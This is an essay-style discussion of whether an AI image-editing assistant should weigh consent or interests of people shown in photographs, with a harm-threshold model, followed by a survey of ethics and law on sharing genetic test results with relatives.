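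According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026), in March 2026 people who uploaded a picture of somebody to the video generator Sora 2 had to attest that the person consented. Users can lie, and even an honest user can be wrong, since the person may have agreed to the photograph without imagining that anyone would turn it into a video. But a false attestation gives the company a clear reason to close the user's account. OpenAI also applied stricter safeguards to videos made from pictures of people, even stricter moderation to pictures of children, and a watermark to any such video that users shared. Digital Watch notes that the company published no outside evaluation of these measures.

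Enrolment is much closer to real permission, because it comes from the depicted person. Sora's "characters" feature let people register their own face and voice, decide who could use them, withdraw access at any time, and review or delete the videos they appeared in. OpenAI also tried to prevent embarrassing uses and large changes to a person's appearance, presumably because someone who lets friends use their likeness has not approved everything those friends might think of. But a user who could not get access to Ben's character could instead upload his photograph and attest that he had agreed. Enrolment also requires people to give the company their face and voice in order to control how others use them.

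With an opt-out, silence counts as permission. The opt-out form for public figures on OpenAI's July 2025 page covered pictures generated from a text prompt, so it would not help Ben, whose colleague is working from a photograph.

Blocking settings leave the same gap. X has a setting that lets users block edits by Grok, but anyone who can see the photograph can still save it and upload it to a different editor. Whoever posted the photograph also controls any setting attached to the post, and here that would be Ben's colleague.

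A company also cannot claim that Ben gave permission years ago by accepting some website's terms. Benn observes that people rarely understand such terms and often cannot practically refuse them. Benn suggests that even a properly informed person arguably cannot give unlimited advance consent to sexual pictures.

The most direct method would be to message Ben and wait for his answer. That seems reasonable for a swimwear picture, but it would spoil the surprise of a leaving card, and for most small edits users would go to another tool. If a company has its assistant refuse whenever it cannot confirm permission, the assistant will refuse nearly everything that involves another person. Accepting the user's word would bring the policy close to the fixed-limits view, with the added step that users must say they have permission. The company could compromise by demanding better proof for more serious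 edits, but then somebody has to decide how serious each edit is.

### The five edits under this view

None of the philosophical accounts requires permission to brighten the picture, because the brightened picture still shows Ben doing what he was really doing. But the editor does need permission if it also lightens his skin, because that alters his likeness in a way neither he nor the user authorised.

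This view gives the stranger in Edit 2 little basis for objecting. It supports a claim against someone making new pictures of them, but this edit makes a picture without them. If they wanted proof that they had been at the party, they would have to base their complaint on something other than control over their likeness.

The view's supporters differ on the hat. De Ruiter's standard allows a picture made without the person's "known, foreseeable, or probable disapproval", so the hat is fine if Ben is likely to laugh. *Deepfakes at Face Value* seems stricter, because the assistant would use Ben's face to show him wearing something he never put on. Its objection doesn't extend to drawing, because a colleague who prints the photograph and adds a hat in felt pen is commenting on Ben through their own handiwork, whereas a realistic edit simulates him. This distinction seems rather elaborate for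 an office joke, but it suggests that the assistant could leave Ben's face alone and add an obviously cartoonish hat.

Edit 4 needs Ben's agreement, and the assistant has only the user's word that he is in on the joke. If Ben uploads the photograph himself and asks to see how he would look in trunks, the assistant can help him.

Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, raises a difficulty about the difference between Edits 3 and 4. Räsänen argues that it is inconsistent to accept online sex work and also think pornographic deepfakes are worse than other deepfakes, as many people do. If sex is nothing special when people consent to it, its presence should not make an unauthorised picture worse, and Ben's complaint about the swimwear would be no more serious than his complaint about the hat. Benn's account suggests the reply that consent works differently for sex. A relative can agree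 to surgery for an unconscious patient but can never agree to sex on the patient's behalf. This shows that most of us treat sexual consent as special, but it doesn't explain why we should.

The picture of Ben asleep fails all three of de Ruiter's tests, because Ben would object, it deceives the manager, and the user intends that deception. Even if Ben had agreed to it to get out of a project, the manager would still have a complaint. De Ruiter allows for such cases, giving the example of an extremist politician who secretly has a fake recording of himself made to stir up ethnic hatred. The politician's consent does not make the recording acceptable, so even if the depicted person's permission comes first, other people's interests can still rule a picture out.

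### Cases where permission looks like the wrong test

If satire needed its target's permission, politicians would face very little of it. *Deepfakes at Face Value* argues that even cruel caricatures don't need permission, because a caricature interprets its subject rather than simulating them. It does not exempt realistic satire, even when labelled, just as admitting to a forgery does not make it permissible. It seems too strict to rule out a gentle, clearly labelled deepfake of a minister while allowing a vicious drawing, although labels don't always work. In 2018 a Belgian party released a clumsy deepfake of Donald Trump in which he said the video was fake, and Rini and Cohen report that some commenters still took it for real. Young's version handles satire better because it treats the right as a presumption that legitimate expression can outweigh, especially when the target is a public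 figure.

Journalism and evidence of abuse are less of a problem for this view than they seem. Nobody thinks a photographer needs a soldier's consent to record a war crime. If a woman asks an assistant to brighten a dark photograph of the man who attacked her, the edit doesn't show him doing anything he didn't do, so he has no veto under Benn's and de Ruiter's arguments. He did have one under OpenAI's July 2025 wording, which is a good reason not to state the view as a rule about all editing. Sharpening his blurred face by inventing the missing detail would be different, because the result might show an innocent man's face. Deepfake methods can also protect witnesses. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* covered the faces of people who had fled anti-gay persecution with those of volunteers, which let viewers see their emotions while hiding their identities.

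Nobody can get permission from everyone in a football crowd, but ordinary edits don't require it. Brightening a photo of the stand, for example, doesn't show the supporters doing anything new. If a user wants the crowd to hold up banners for a political party, however, each recognisable supporter would appear to endorse it. The difficulty of asking thousands of people doesn't justify presuming that they agree. The assistant could offer a crowd of invented people instead.

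Children cannot give the consent that Benn's argument requires, and no parent can give it for them, so making a sexual picture from a child's photograph always wrongs the child. US law has covered doctored sexual images of identifiable children since 1996. For harmless edits, proponents of the view have to let parents decide, as parents already do about much weightier matters such as operations. An assistant asked to put a crown on a toddler usually can't tell whether the user is the child's mother or a neighbour. This hardly matters for a crown, but it would matter more if the neighbour wanted a realistic picture of the child in his own living room.

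The dead cannot agree to anything new, though some leave instructions. The actor Robin Williams barred commercial use of his image and voice for 25 years after his death. When someone leaves no instructions, de Ruiter would ask the next of kin, because they are best placed to know what the person wanted and to protect that person's reputation. Young doubts that a right based on a living person's autonomy applies so straightforwardly to the dead. In everyday use, the request often comes from the next of kin, as when a man asks an assistant to repair a torn photograph of his late mother and make her smile. His sister may think that their mother never smiled like that. De Ruiter acknowledges that relatives sometimes disagree, particularly over money, but offers no rule for deciding between them.

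## The view that everyone's interests should be weighed

Supporters of weighing think an assistant should compare how much is at stake for everyone a request affects. If a man wants his late mother to smile in a photograph and his sister objects that she never smiled like that, the assistant would ask which of them has more at stake. If a request would amuse the user but embarrass Ben, who is absent, the user's amusement gets no extra weight because the user is the one typing.

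### Instructions and interests

When a user shares a photograph of an office party, only the user can tell the assistant what to do with it, but that doesn't mean only the user's interests count. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without violating the safety codes that protect other people. A client's neighbours have no say over the kitchen tiles, but they have an interest in the shared wall staying up, and that interest is no weaker because the client is paying the contractor.

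Democratic theorists make a stronger claim, the all-affected principle, which says that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, connects it with the Latin maxim that what touches all must have the approval of all, and with the idea that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, restates a version he first defended in 2007, that the people making a decision should include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. Goodin needs the word "possible" because nobody can know whom a vote will affect before knowing its result. Since some possible outcome would affect almost everybody, the principle points to a single worldwide electorate, which Goodin accepts as the ideal.

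Goodin distinguishes between including affected people in a decision and including their interests, so Ben's interests can count even though he has no vote on the picture. Giving people a vote is usually the best way to include their interests, because they know those interests best. But small children and future generations can't vote, so somebody else has to protect their interests. A guardian can do this if he knows what is good for the person and is willing to act on it, even when that means some personal sacrifice. Neither the assistant nor the user makes a very good guardian for Ben, since the assistant has never met him and the user wants the picture. For people in the distant future, whom no guardian could know or care much about individually, Goodin prefers general duties laid down as public policy. General duties also suit an assistant that will edit pictures of millions of people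 it never hears from.

The principle leaves open how much each person's interests should count. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö notes that some supporters want everyone affected to have an equal chance of taking part, while others want influence to be proportional to people's stakes. Tännsjö thinks the second version fits better with democracy as a way of adding up interests. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, argues that if people's interests give them the right to take part, it is not obvious that their rights should be equal. With equal votes, Ben and the user would tie, but if influence depended on stakes, Ben would easily prevail on the swimwear and probably lose on the hat.

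### Justifying a policy to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a different way of taking everyone into account. Under the test in his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it would break any set of general principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that each person may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and that a reasonable person drops the objection if every alternative would burden somebody else more heavily. People cannot pool their objections, so many small complaints never outweigh one serious one.

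Suppose the principle lets assistants depict colleagues in swimwear on request. Ben has a serious complaint against it, while any user's strongest complaint against a ban is that it spoils a joke. It makes no difference whether one user wants the joke or a million do.

Ben's complaint need not be about his welfare either. In the encyclopedia's example, a lawn will survive if only a tenth of the population walks on it, and a rule reserves this privilege for a racial minority. People can reasonably reject the rule because of what it implies about them, even if the alternative is that nobody walks on the grass. Similarly, Ben could object to a rule that treats his body as raw material for his colleagues' jokes, even if a particular picture did him no measurable harm. Scanlon's test can therefore address some of the concerns behind the permission view without giving Ben a veto over every edit.

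### Alignment among four parties

Much of the earlier work on alignment, the task of getting an AI system to act on the right goals or values, treated it as a relationship between one system and one person or group. In a 2024 chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes people who never use the assistant. They counted an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favoured one party at another's expense. They wanted assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal" to users. An assistant could fail by helping a user to dominate other people, or by restricting users too much for the sake of a collective goal.

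The scheme includes Ben only as a part of society, which is an odd way to describe one person. It also depends heavily on the word "disproportionately", for which Gabriel and Keeling gave no formula. They doubted that anyone knew how to balance one person's benefit against another's harm, or that it would always be right to try. People have rights, such as the right to privacy, that an assistant should respect rather than weigh. Gabriel and Keeling thought that judgements about proportion should rest on principles the public had endorsed through a fair process.

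Gabriel developed that last idea further in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), a talk arguing that neither following human intentions nor being "helpful, honest and harmless" gives due weight to the need to justify AI systems to the people they affect. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) published the argument under the same title in *Philosophical Studies*. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest that a form of contractualism centred on impartial deliberation could also guide an AI system's own moral reasoning efficiently. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) builds on the four-party account but concentrates on what developers owe users who come to rely on their assistants, which leaves Ben in roughly the same position as Erickson's fiduciary proposal did.

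### Each reply as a policy

A model gives much the same reply to everyone who sends it much the same request, so Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending a message and to choose the best response to all of them. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million would use its help to hurt others. It can help with other tasks even if most senders mean harm, because those senders could do little damage or because the rest benefit so much.

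The calculation that compared hats with swimwear under the fixed-limits view can be adapted to this. Let *q* be the share of senders whose use of the picture would harm the absent person. Each harmful use does harm *h*, and only the other senders now get the benefit *b*. Finally, *w* is the weight given to the absent person's interests, with *w* = 1 meaning that they count exactly as much as the user's. For each request, complying produces an average benefit of (1 − *q*) × *b* and an average weighted harm of *q* × *w* × *h*. The benefit is larger when

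*q* < *b* / (*b* + *w* × *h*).

With *b* = 1 and *w* = 1, a harm of 30 gives a threshold of 1/31, or about 3.2%, and a harm of 500 gives 1/501, or about 0.2%. The values of *b*, *w* and *h* are invented. If *h* is 30 and 32 of the 1,000 senders do harm, the total harm is 960 and the other 968 senders get a benefit of 1 each, so complying does slightly more good than harm. With 33 harmful senders, it does more harm than good. If *h* is 500, two harmful senders are enough for the harm to outweigh the benefit.

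The formula does not require malice. A kind user who puts a comic wig on Ben, not knowing that he is having chemotherapy, belongs in *q* along with the bullies. The formula also leaves out any benefit harmful users get from their pictures, although counting it would move the two thresholds above only slightly.

Refusing achieves less if users can go to another image editor. If honest and malicious users do so equally often, the benefits and harms of refusing shrink together, and the answer need not change. But somebody with a grudge is presumably more persistent than somebody making a card. A refusal would then stop a larger share of the harmless pictures than of the harmful ones, which is a reason to set the threshold for refusing somewhat higher.

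### The hat, the swimwear and the nap

The table applies the formula to Edits 3 to 5 and to milder versions of two of them. It keeps *b* and *w* at 1, and every other input is invented.

| Edit | Harm *h* | Threshold | Assumed *q* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Silly hat for a leaving card | 5 | 16.7% | 2% | Make it |
| 4. Swimwear | 500 | 0.2% | 5% | Refuse |
| Milder 4: beach background, shirt and shorts | 30 | 3.2% | 1% | Make it |
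| 5. Realistic nap, user gives no purpose | 500 | 0.2% | 1% | Refuse |
| 5. Realistic nap, user plans to fool the manager | 500 | 0.2% | Nearly 100% | Refuse |
| Milder 5: cartoon nap with a nightcap | 5 | 16.7% | 1% | Make it |

The milder edits do well because they reduce the harm to Ben with little loss to most honest users. A picture of him on a beach in a shirt would hurt him less if it got around, and it would attract fewer people who want to humiliate somebody. A joke about his holiday works about as well if he is dressed. Adding a nightcap and a string of floating Zs would make the nap picture useless as evidence, but it would still work for teasing him about Monday mornings. Before refusing, an assistant that weighs interests should therefore look for a version that keeps most of the benefit. The fixed-limits view doesn't forbid this, but it gives the assistant no reason to think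 of it when the request breaks no rule.

The user's purpose matters here as evidence. Scanlon argues that intentions do not directly settle whether an act is permissible, although they help predict what somebody will do. If the user mentions the manager, the assistant learns what will probably happen to the picture, and *q* among people who say such things is close to 1.

### Many small pleasures and one serious harm

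Adding up benefits and harms can justify sacrificing one person for the convenience of many. Suppose only 0.1% of swimwear requests led to harm, half the threshold. By complying with a million requests, the assistant would give 999,000 users a small pleasure and badly hurt 1,000 people. If each harm counts 500 times as much as each pleasure, the total favours complying by 999,000 to 500,000. But no user could plausibly tell a victim that the joke mattered more.

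The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a woman called Blue faces 100 days of pain and many other people face 10 days each. A doctor can treat either Blue or the others. Adding up the days favors treating the others if there are more than ten of them, but Parfit thinks most of us would treat Blue.

Refusing to add up different people's interests also has odd results. In another of Parfit's cases, Blue and a million other people will die at 30 unless helped. One option lets Blue live to 70 and does nothing for anyone else, and the other lets all of them live to 35. Nobody else would gain as much as Blue, so a strict person-by-person comparison favors giving her the 40 years, which Parfit considers clearly wrong.

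Risk causes more trouble for the person-by-person test. If a careful driver kills Bob in an unavoidable accident, Bob's complaint against allowing cars is far stronger than anyone's complaint about having to take the bus. By that reasoning, society would have to ban driving, and probably photo editing too. Most contractualists, including Scanlon in his later work, now judge a policy at least partly by each person's prospects before any harm occurs. Before the accident, the benefits to Bob of living among cars outweigh his tiny risk of death. Ben may likewise gain from a policy that allows silly hats, especially if he makes leaving cards himself.

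Some absent people get nothing in return. The encyclopedia's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who has no use for aeroplanes and is killed by debris falling from one. Someone who never uses an AI editor but appears in other people's photographs is in a similar position. One reply is that Jeb benefits from a general freedom to live as he likes, which sometimes exposes other people to small risks. That seems a decent defence of the hat, but it is much weaker for the swimwear, since few people need to undress their colleagues in pictures to live as they like.

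Judging each person's risk in advance can also give absent people too little weight when the user's loss is certain and theirs is only possible. In philosopher Sophia Reibetanz's example, 100 people are working in a field with one unexploded mine, and Z can disarm it only by catching pneumonia. If Z refuses, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad. On this view, Z may refuse because no single worker's 1% risk outweighs Z's certain pneumonia, though it seems plain that Z should disarm the mine. A user who uploads a contact list of 100 people to save a few minutes could use the same excuse. Adding up the risks would protect the people on the list, so rejecting all addition would not reliably help those who are absent.

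A better fix is to keep the weighing but add side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, however the interests add up. Goodin derives limits like these from democracy, arguing that any reason for counting people's votes is also a reason never to put genocide to the vote. Similarly, if the assistant weighs Ben's interests because he matters as much as the user does, that is also a reason to rule out some ways of treating him altogether.

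Anthropic combines the two methods. The January 2026 constitution lists seven "hard constraints" that filter what Claude may do, and leaves most other decisions to judgement. Only the ban on child sexual abuse material is specifically about depicted people, so under the constitution alone, Claude would have to weigh the interests involved in a sexualised picture of an adult. Protecting Ben from Edit 4 in every case would require an additional constraint.

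Giving irreversible harm a higher *w* is a less drastic change. If the assistant wrongly refuses, the user can explain and ask again, but nobody can take back a picture after it has spread. With *h* = 500 and *w* = 10, the threshold drops from about 0.2% to 0.02%, or one sender in 5,000, and the million swimwear requests no longer pass. Whoever sets the numbers must avoid counting permanence twice, once in *h* and again in *w*. A higher weight still gives Ben no guarantee, because a small enough *q* would fall below any threshold.

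### What the assistant cannot know

An assistant sees one request and has to guess about the other 999 senders. For the hat, it only has to tell whether the harmful share is nearer 2% or 17%, and common sense is often enough for that. For a harm of 500, it has to tell 0.1% from 0.3%, which nobody could do from a single conversation. Weighing is therefore least reliable where mistakes do the most harm. This is a good reason to leave the most serious edits to a fixed rule, which the company can base on complaints and large numbers of requests.

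The policy also affects *q*. If saying "it's for a leaving card" reliably gets a picture made, people with other plans will learn to say it. Anthropic argues that users who give false context take on at least part of the responsibility for the resulting harm, which is fair to the company but does little to help Ben. Users can also split a task into harmless-looking pieces, asking first to close Ben's eyes, then to lower his head and finally to put a desk under it. An assistant that thinks in terms of policies should judge the picture these steps would produce. The milder edit, the cartoon nap, is again useful because it remains reasonable even if the assistant's estimate of *q* is off by a factor of ten.

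### What users can claim for themselves

Equal weight may seem unfair to users, who came to the assistant for help and may be paying for it. Gabriel and Keeling accept that the idea of an assistant probably allows some partiality towards its user, so strict impartiality may not be necessary. Anthropic also allows some partiality. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

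The formula shows how much difference partiality makes. If Ben's interests count half as much as the user's, *w* is 0.5. The threshold for a harm of 30 then rises from 3.2% to 6.25%, which could change the answer in a close case. The threshold for a harm of 500 rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, and on the table's figures the assistant still refuses both the swimwear and the realistic nap. A modest preference for the user therefore mainly affects small, everyday edits, where that preference is easiest to justify.

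Favouring someone's projects is also different from discounting the harm those projects do. A mother may pay for her own child's piano lessons rather than a stranger's, but she may not steal the stranger's piano for her child. Likewise, an assistant can put all its effort into the user's leaving card and none into Ben's errands while still giving full weight to the harm the card might do him.

### A judge nobody appointed

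An assistant that compares people's interests is acting something like a judge who has heard only one side, and neither Ben nor the user gave it that job. This would be a problem even if models weighed interests perfectly fairly. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three ways of giving a model its values: crowdsourcing them, training on people's ratings of its answers, and training on written principles. They conclude that none gives a model the political legitimacy to take sides where reasonable people disagree about morality. Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, objects to Anthropic's approach in particular. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she complains that the constitution is "about vibes, not rights" and calls for outside supervision.

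Defenders can answer that companies that set fixed limits also weigh people's interests, but do so in advance. Many of the judgements are fairly uncontroversial, since hardly anyone thinks people should forge evidence against colleagues. The objection is more serious for requests that decent people disagree about, such as help with a cruel but truthful memoir about a living parent.

The problem is even more serious at scale, because a single model can settle the same kind of conflict in the same way millions of times. If the user's claim is always slightly stronger, the absent person always loses. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract from the AI & Humanity Lab, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, which can be a reason for some randomness in automated decisions. A lottery might work for something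 people can apply for only once, but it would not work for photo editing, where a user who lost could try again.

It would help more to change who sets the weights. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) compares letting the people affected decide what AI systems should align with and leaving that decision to experts in ethics. A company that preferred the first option could assemble a panel that included people who appear in other people's photographs as well as its own customers. The panel could decide how much worse it is to be shown in unwelcome swimwear than in an unwelcome hat, and which edits no benefit could justify. The assistant would still have to estimate *q*, but it would no longer decide how much weight to give Ben's interests.

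## The view that some information is shared, and what genetics teaches about it

Ben and the user have separate interests in one picture. Other information is about several people at once, which makes it harder to say whose permission an assistant needs or whose secret it is keeping. Doctors have faced this problem for decades, because one person's genetic test also reveals something about their relatives. Supporters of the shared-information view take genetics as their model and think everyone the information is about has some claim to it.

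### A father's test result

Suppose a woman pastes her father's hospital letter into an assistant and learns that he has a harmful variant of BRCA1, a gene that helps cells repair their DNA. Everyone has two copies of the gene, one from each parent. Her father has one faulty copy and one working copy, and he passed one of them on to her at random, so she has a 50% chance of having the variant. Her brother has the same chance, and a child of hers would have a 25% chance.

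About 72% of women with such a variant develop breast cancer by the age of 80, compared with about 12% of women in general. Before she read the letter, the daughter could assume that her risk was about 12%. Now, without a test, her best estimate is (0.5 × 72%) + (0.5 × 12%), or 42%. A test would change the figure to about 72% or 12%. If she has the variant, she may be able to lower her risk. *Direct letters to relatives at risk of hereditary cancer* (Ehrencrona, Öfverholm and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies link monitoring and preventive surgery to a fall of more than 90% in cancer cases among women with variants in BRCA1 or the related gene BRCA2. The result matters more to her than to her father, because few men with the variant get breast cancer.

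A child's test can also reveal a parent's genetic status. If the woman's grown-up daughter takes the test and has the variant, the woman almost certainly has it too, and she could learn this even if she had decided not to find out.

### Personal and joint accounts

Doctors have traditionally treated a genetic result like any other medical fact about a patient. Under this personal account model, the patient decides who hears about the result, and the doctor may overrule that decision only for a strong reason, such as preventing serious harm. In 2004 Michael Parker and Anneke Lucassen proposed a joint account model instead. Genetic information would belong to the family by default, much as a joint bank account belongs to all its holders, and a doctor would need a good reason to withhold it from a relative.

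Parker and Lucassen argue mainly from fairness. To interpret the father's result, a clinic will ask about his mother's ovarian cancer and his aunt's breast cancer, often without either woman's permission. He benefits from facts about his relatives, so he has a weak claim to stop them benefiting from facts about him. They also worry that people will lose trust in doctors who knew of a danger to them and kept quiet.

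In serious cases the two models usually lead to the same action, since a high risk of a preventable cancer can justify telling the daughter under either. They differ over milder conditions, over who has to supply the reasons, and over what to do when a patient's wishes are unclear. Outright refusals to tell relatives are rare, according to *Approaching confidentiality at a familial level in genomic medicine*, but patients often put it off or never get round to it. If the father promised three years ago to ring his son, and the son now comes to the same clinic knowing nothing, a doctor using the personal account model has to work out what the old promise permits. Under the joint account model, the doctor starts by assuming that the son is allowed to know.

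The joint account need not cover everything in the father's medical file. *Is this knowledge mine and nobody else's?* reports interviews with 33 patients, who tended to see the variant as the family's and the daily effects of their illness as more personal. Clinicians can sometimes respect that difference by testing a relative for a known variant without saying which family member it was found in. However, *Beyond individualism* reports that clinicians worry relatives will guess who it was, which could damage a relationship that was already bad enough to delay the news.

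### The right to see and the right to block

The bank comparison is imperfect because banks send statements to joint account holders, whereas a son who has never heard of the variant has no reason to ask about it. His right to see the information does little for him unless somebody has a duty to tell him it exists, and that duty is more demanding than a rule against hiding things.

The philosopher Matthew Liao doubts that genetic information is familial enough to support the model. About a third of cases of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, come from new mutations. Even inherited variants do not concern all relatives equally, since identical twins share far more DNA than a grandfather and grandson. This is a good objection to giving everyone in a family the same claim, but a weaker objection to the idea that a relative's claim grows with how much the result reveals about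 them.

In a legal thought experiment, X and Y are identical twins. X learns that he has a fatal genetic disease, which means that Y has it too. X wants to tell the press, and Y asks a court to stop him. X says he is only talking about his own body, while Y's lawyers argue that the information is shared and that disclosing it requires both twins' consent. English law has no clear answer, and a court would have to weigh Y's privacy against X's freedom of expression. The thought experiment's inventors tentatively expect Y to win if the twins are ordinary people. Publication could lead Y to lose a job or insurance and change how everyone sees him, whereas X could still tell his friends if he were barred from telling the press.

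Parker and Lucassen defended a right to see, which lets the daughter learn what her father's test revealed about her, whereas Y wants a right to block, which would stop his brother from telling outsiders. Someone can accept the right to see and still be wary of the right to block, because if every relative could use it, a woman might need her cousins' agreement before writing about her own breast cancer. But without any such right, one person's choice to put her DNA in a public database can expose her whole family, since police have identified suspects through partial matches with a relative's DNA.

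### The right not to know

Some people would rather not learn their genetic risks. They may have a right not to know, and in several jurisdictions the law backs this right. *Genomic findings with familial implications* reports a dispute about whether a warning breaches it. Some argue that it does not, because the person can still decline the test. Others think that hearing of a raised risk is already a breach. The daughter's case supports the second view, since the letter alone raised her estimate from 12% to 42% and she cannot unlearn that.

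Tiller and Otlowski (2025), in *Clinicians' discretion to contact patients' at‐risk relatives about their genetic risk*, offer two replies to the objection that contacting relatives takes away their choice not to know. First, clinics already give patients a letter to pass on to the family, and a relative who gets it from a cousin has no more choice about knowing than one who gets it from the clinic by post. Second, few people would want to remain ignorant of a serious risk that they could reduce. The second reply is convincing for BRCA1, but much less so for an untreatable disease, where the news may bring years of dread and nothing useful to do.

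In *Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics*, de Wert, van El and colleagues (2025) favour more active contact with relatives who face a high risk of serious, avoidable harm. They advise against contacting relatives directly or relaxing confidentiality when a variant seldom causes disease or treatment can do little.

### Whether genes are special

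Genetic exceptionalism is the belief that genetic information differs enough from other medical information to need its own rules. There are good reasons to doubt it. A man's HIV infection matters to his wife, and his tuberculosis matters to everyone he lives with. A doctor who asks how old someone's grandmother was when she died is collecting genetic information of a sort, without a test. Some DNA changes arise only in a tumour, and relatives cannot inherit them.

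If genes are not special, we could put genetic results back under the personal account, or we could treat other information as shared when it is just as much about somebody else. The second seems better. The daughter has a claim to her father's result because it is about her and could help her, and information that has nothing to do with DNA can also be about someone and help them. A message in which two brothers discuss their sister's debts is about her in much the same way.

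### What the law requires of patients and doctors

*Article L1131-1 of the French Public Health Code*, available in English from French Business Law, makes patients with a serious inherited condition responsible for telling relatives who may be affected, if those relatives could have preventive measures or treatment. The duty covers relatives whose contact details the patient has or can get. A patient who would rather not tell them can ask the doctor to write instead, inviting them to see a geneticist without naming the patient, the variant or the risk. French clinicians have used these letters sparingly, partly because an anonymous warning from a hospital can frighten whoever opens it.

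*Décret no 2023-1426 du 30 décembre 2023* (Ministère de la Santé et de la Prévention, 2023) extended the duty to findings unrelated to the reason for the test, if the patient has agreed to hear them. It also covers patients who have died or cannot express their wishes. If such a patient had not objected, a doctor who suspects a serious condition that can be prevented or treated can ask the relatives whether to run the test. One relative's agreement is enough, and everyone the doctor contacted may then see the result, including those who refused.

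Australian law allows, but does not require, clinicians to share a patient's genetic information with a genetic relative without the patient's consent. *Using and disclosing genetic information in the case of a serious threat* (2025), guidance from the national privacy regulator, the OAIC, sets out the conditions. The clinician must have obtained the information while treating the patient and must reasonably believe that telling the relative is necessary to reduce a serious threat to that relative's life, health or safety. The clinician must also follow binding national guidelines, which require reasonable steps to get the patient's consent first. These federal rules cover private clinics, while state laws apply to public hospitals. The regulator says clinicians do not have to track down every relative.

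If a father refuses to tell his daughter about his BRCA1 result, his doctor in France could remind him that he is breaking the law, and a private doctor in Australia could write to her. A doctor in the United States could not tell her, because the federal privacy rule forbids telling relatives without the patient's consent, as *The law of genetic privacy* explains. Courts have also considered whether doctors sometimes have a duty to warn relatives, not just permission to tell them.

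### How many relatives find out

In *Do people with hereditary cancer syndromes inform their at-risk relatives?*, Ahsan, Levi and colleagues (2023) pooled research on families with inherited cancer risks. They found that 94% of patients had told at least one relative, but only 70% of the 11,711 relatives at risk had been informed. Parents, siblings and children were informed more often than second-degree relatives such as aunts and grandchildren (83% against 58%), and women more often than men (79% against 67%). Of the informed relatives whom researchers followed up, 43% took a test. Multiplying 70% by 43% suggests that about 30% of relatives at risk are informed and tested, although the two rates come from different groups and rest largely on what patients told researchers.

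The barrier to sharing that appeared in the most studies was having lost touch with relatives, followed by fear of upsetting them. Fewer studies found patients who considered the information too private or saw no reason to share it, so secrecy does not seem to be the main obstacle. The joint account model gives doctors a reason to overrule a secretive patient, but it does not help them find relatives the patient has lost touch with. Even relatives who are told may struggle to get a test. In *Breast Cancer Genetic Services in a South African Setting*, only 20.1% of parents, siblings and children took one.

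In a randomised trial of 165 Swedish families between 2020 and 2023, Ehrencrona and colleagues found no clear benefit from clinics offering to write directly to patients' relatives. In both groups, patients and staff listed the relatives at risk, and staff encouraged the patients to tell them. In one group, the clinic also offered to write to the relatives. Within a year, 71% of relatives in that group had contacted a genetics clinic, compared with 67% in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Earlier studies, which were mostly not randomised, had found a larger difference, with 63% of relatives taking up genetic counselling when clinics contacted them directly, against 35% when the family passed on the news.

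The trial may have missed a modest benefit, and patients who objected to telling relatives may have declined to take part. Sweden also has cheap public healthcare, and making the list may have prompted patients to contact their relatives. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect much from letters where families already get that kind of help. Patients vetoed letters to 38 relatives, yet 30 of those relatives contacted a clinic anyway. A patient who refuses a letter may want to tell the relative in person.

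### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, which OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec calls for, is a wider theory that explains why the daughter may learn about her father's variant and his employer may not. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set it out in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. She judges whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or for a fee. Changing one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. For example, a patient tells a doctor about his drinking so that the doctor can treat him. If the doctor then tells the patient's boss, that is a violation, though only the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed.

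In Nissenbaum's theory, a new flow of information that breaks existing norms is suspect, but it may still be justified if it serves the values and purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. The joint account model can be defended this way. Telling the daughter breaks the norm that doctors keep patients' results to themselves, but it serves a purpose of medicine by helping to prevent her cancer. Telling a newspaper about X's disease has no medical justification. The theory therefore supports the daughter's right to see and gives Y some support for a right to block, without assuming that genes are special.

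The theory is harder to apply where norms have not settled. People have a fair idea of who may share photographs of an office party, but are much less sure who may put one into an image editor. Researchers who now use the theory to test AI models face the same difficulty when deciding which flows of information count as appropriate.

### Medical letters, chat logs and group photographs

The father's letter is the closest match to the genetic case. When the daughter asks what it means, the assistant should explain the variant and her own 50% chance of having inherited it, because that part is about her. If she then wants a summary for her brother, it should include the variant and how to contact a genetics clinic. It should normally leave out the father's depression, even if the hospital mentioned it on the same page. The assistant can do this without refusing anything, and helping her with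 a tactful message might help the brother more than a rule about who owns the result.

In an OAIC example, a patient brings his doctor a home test that suggests haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron. The regulator suggests that retesting in a suitable laboratory might be a reasonable step before the doctor tells the patient's siblings. An assistant that reads a home test result should likewise suggest checking that it is accurate before the user alarms the family.

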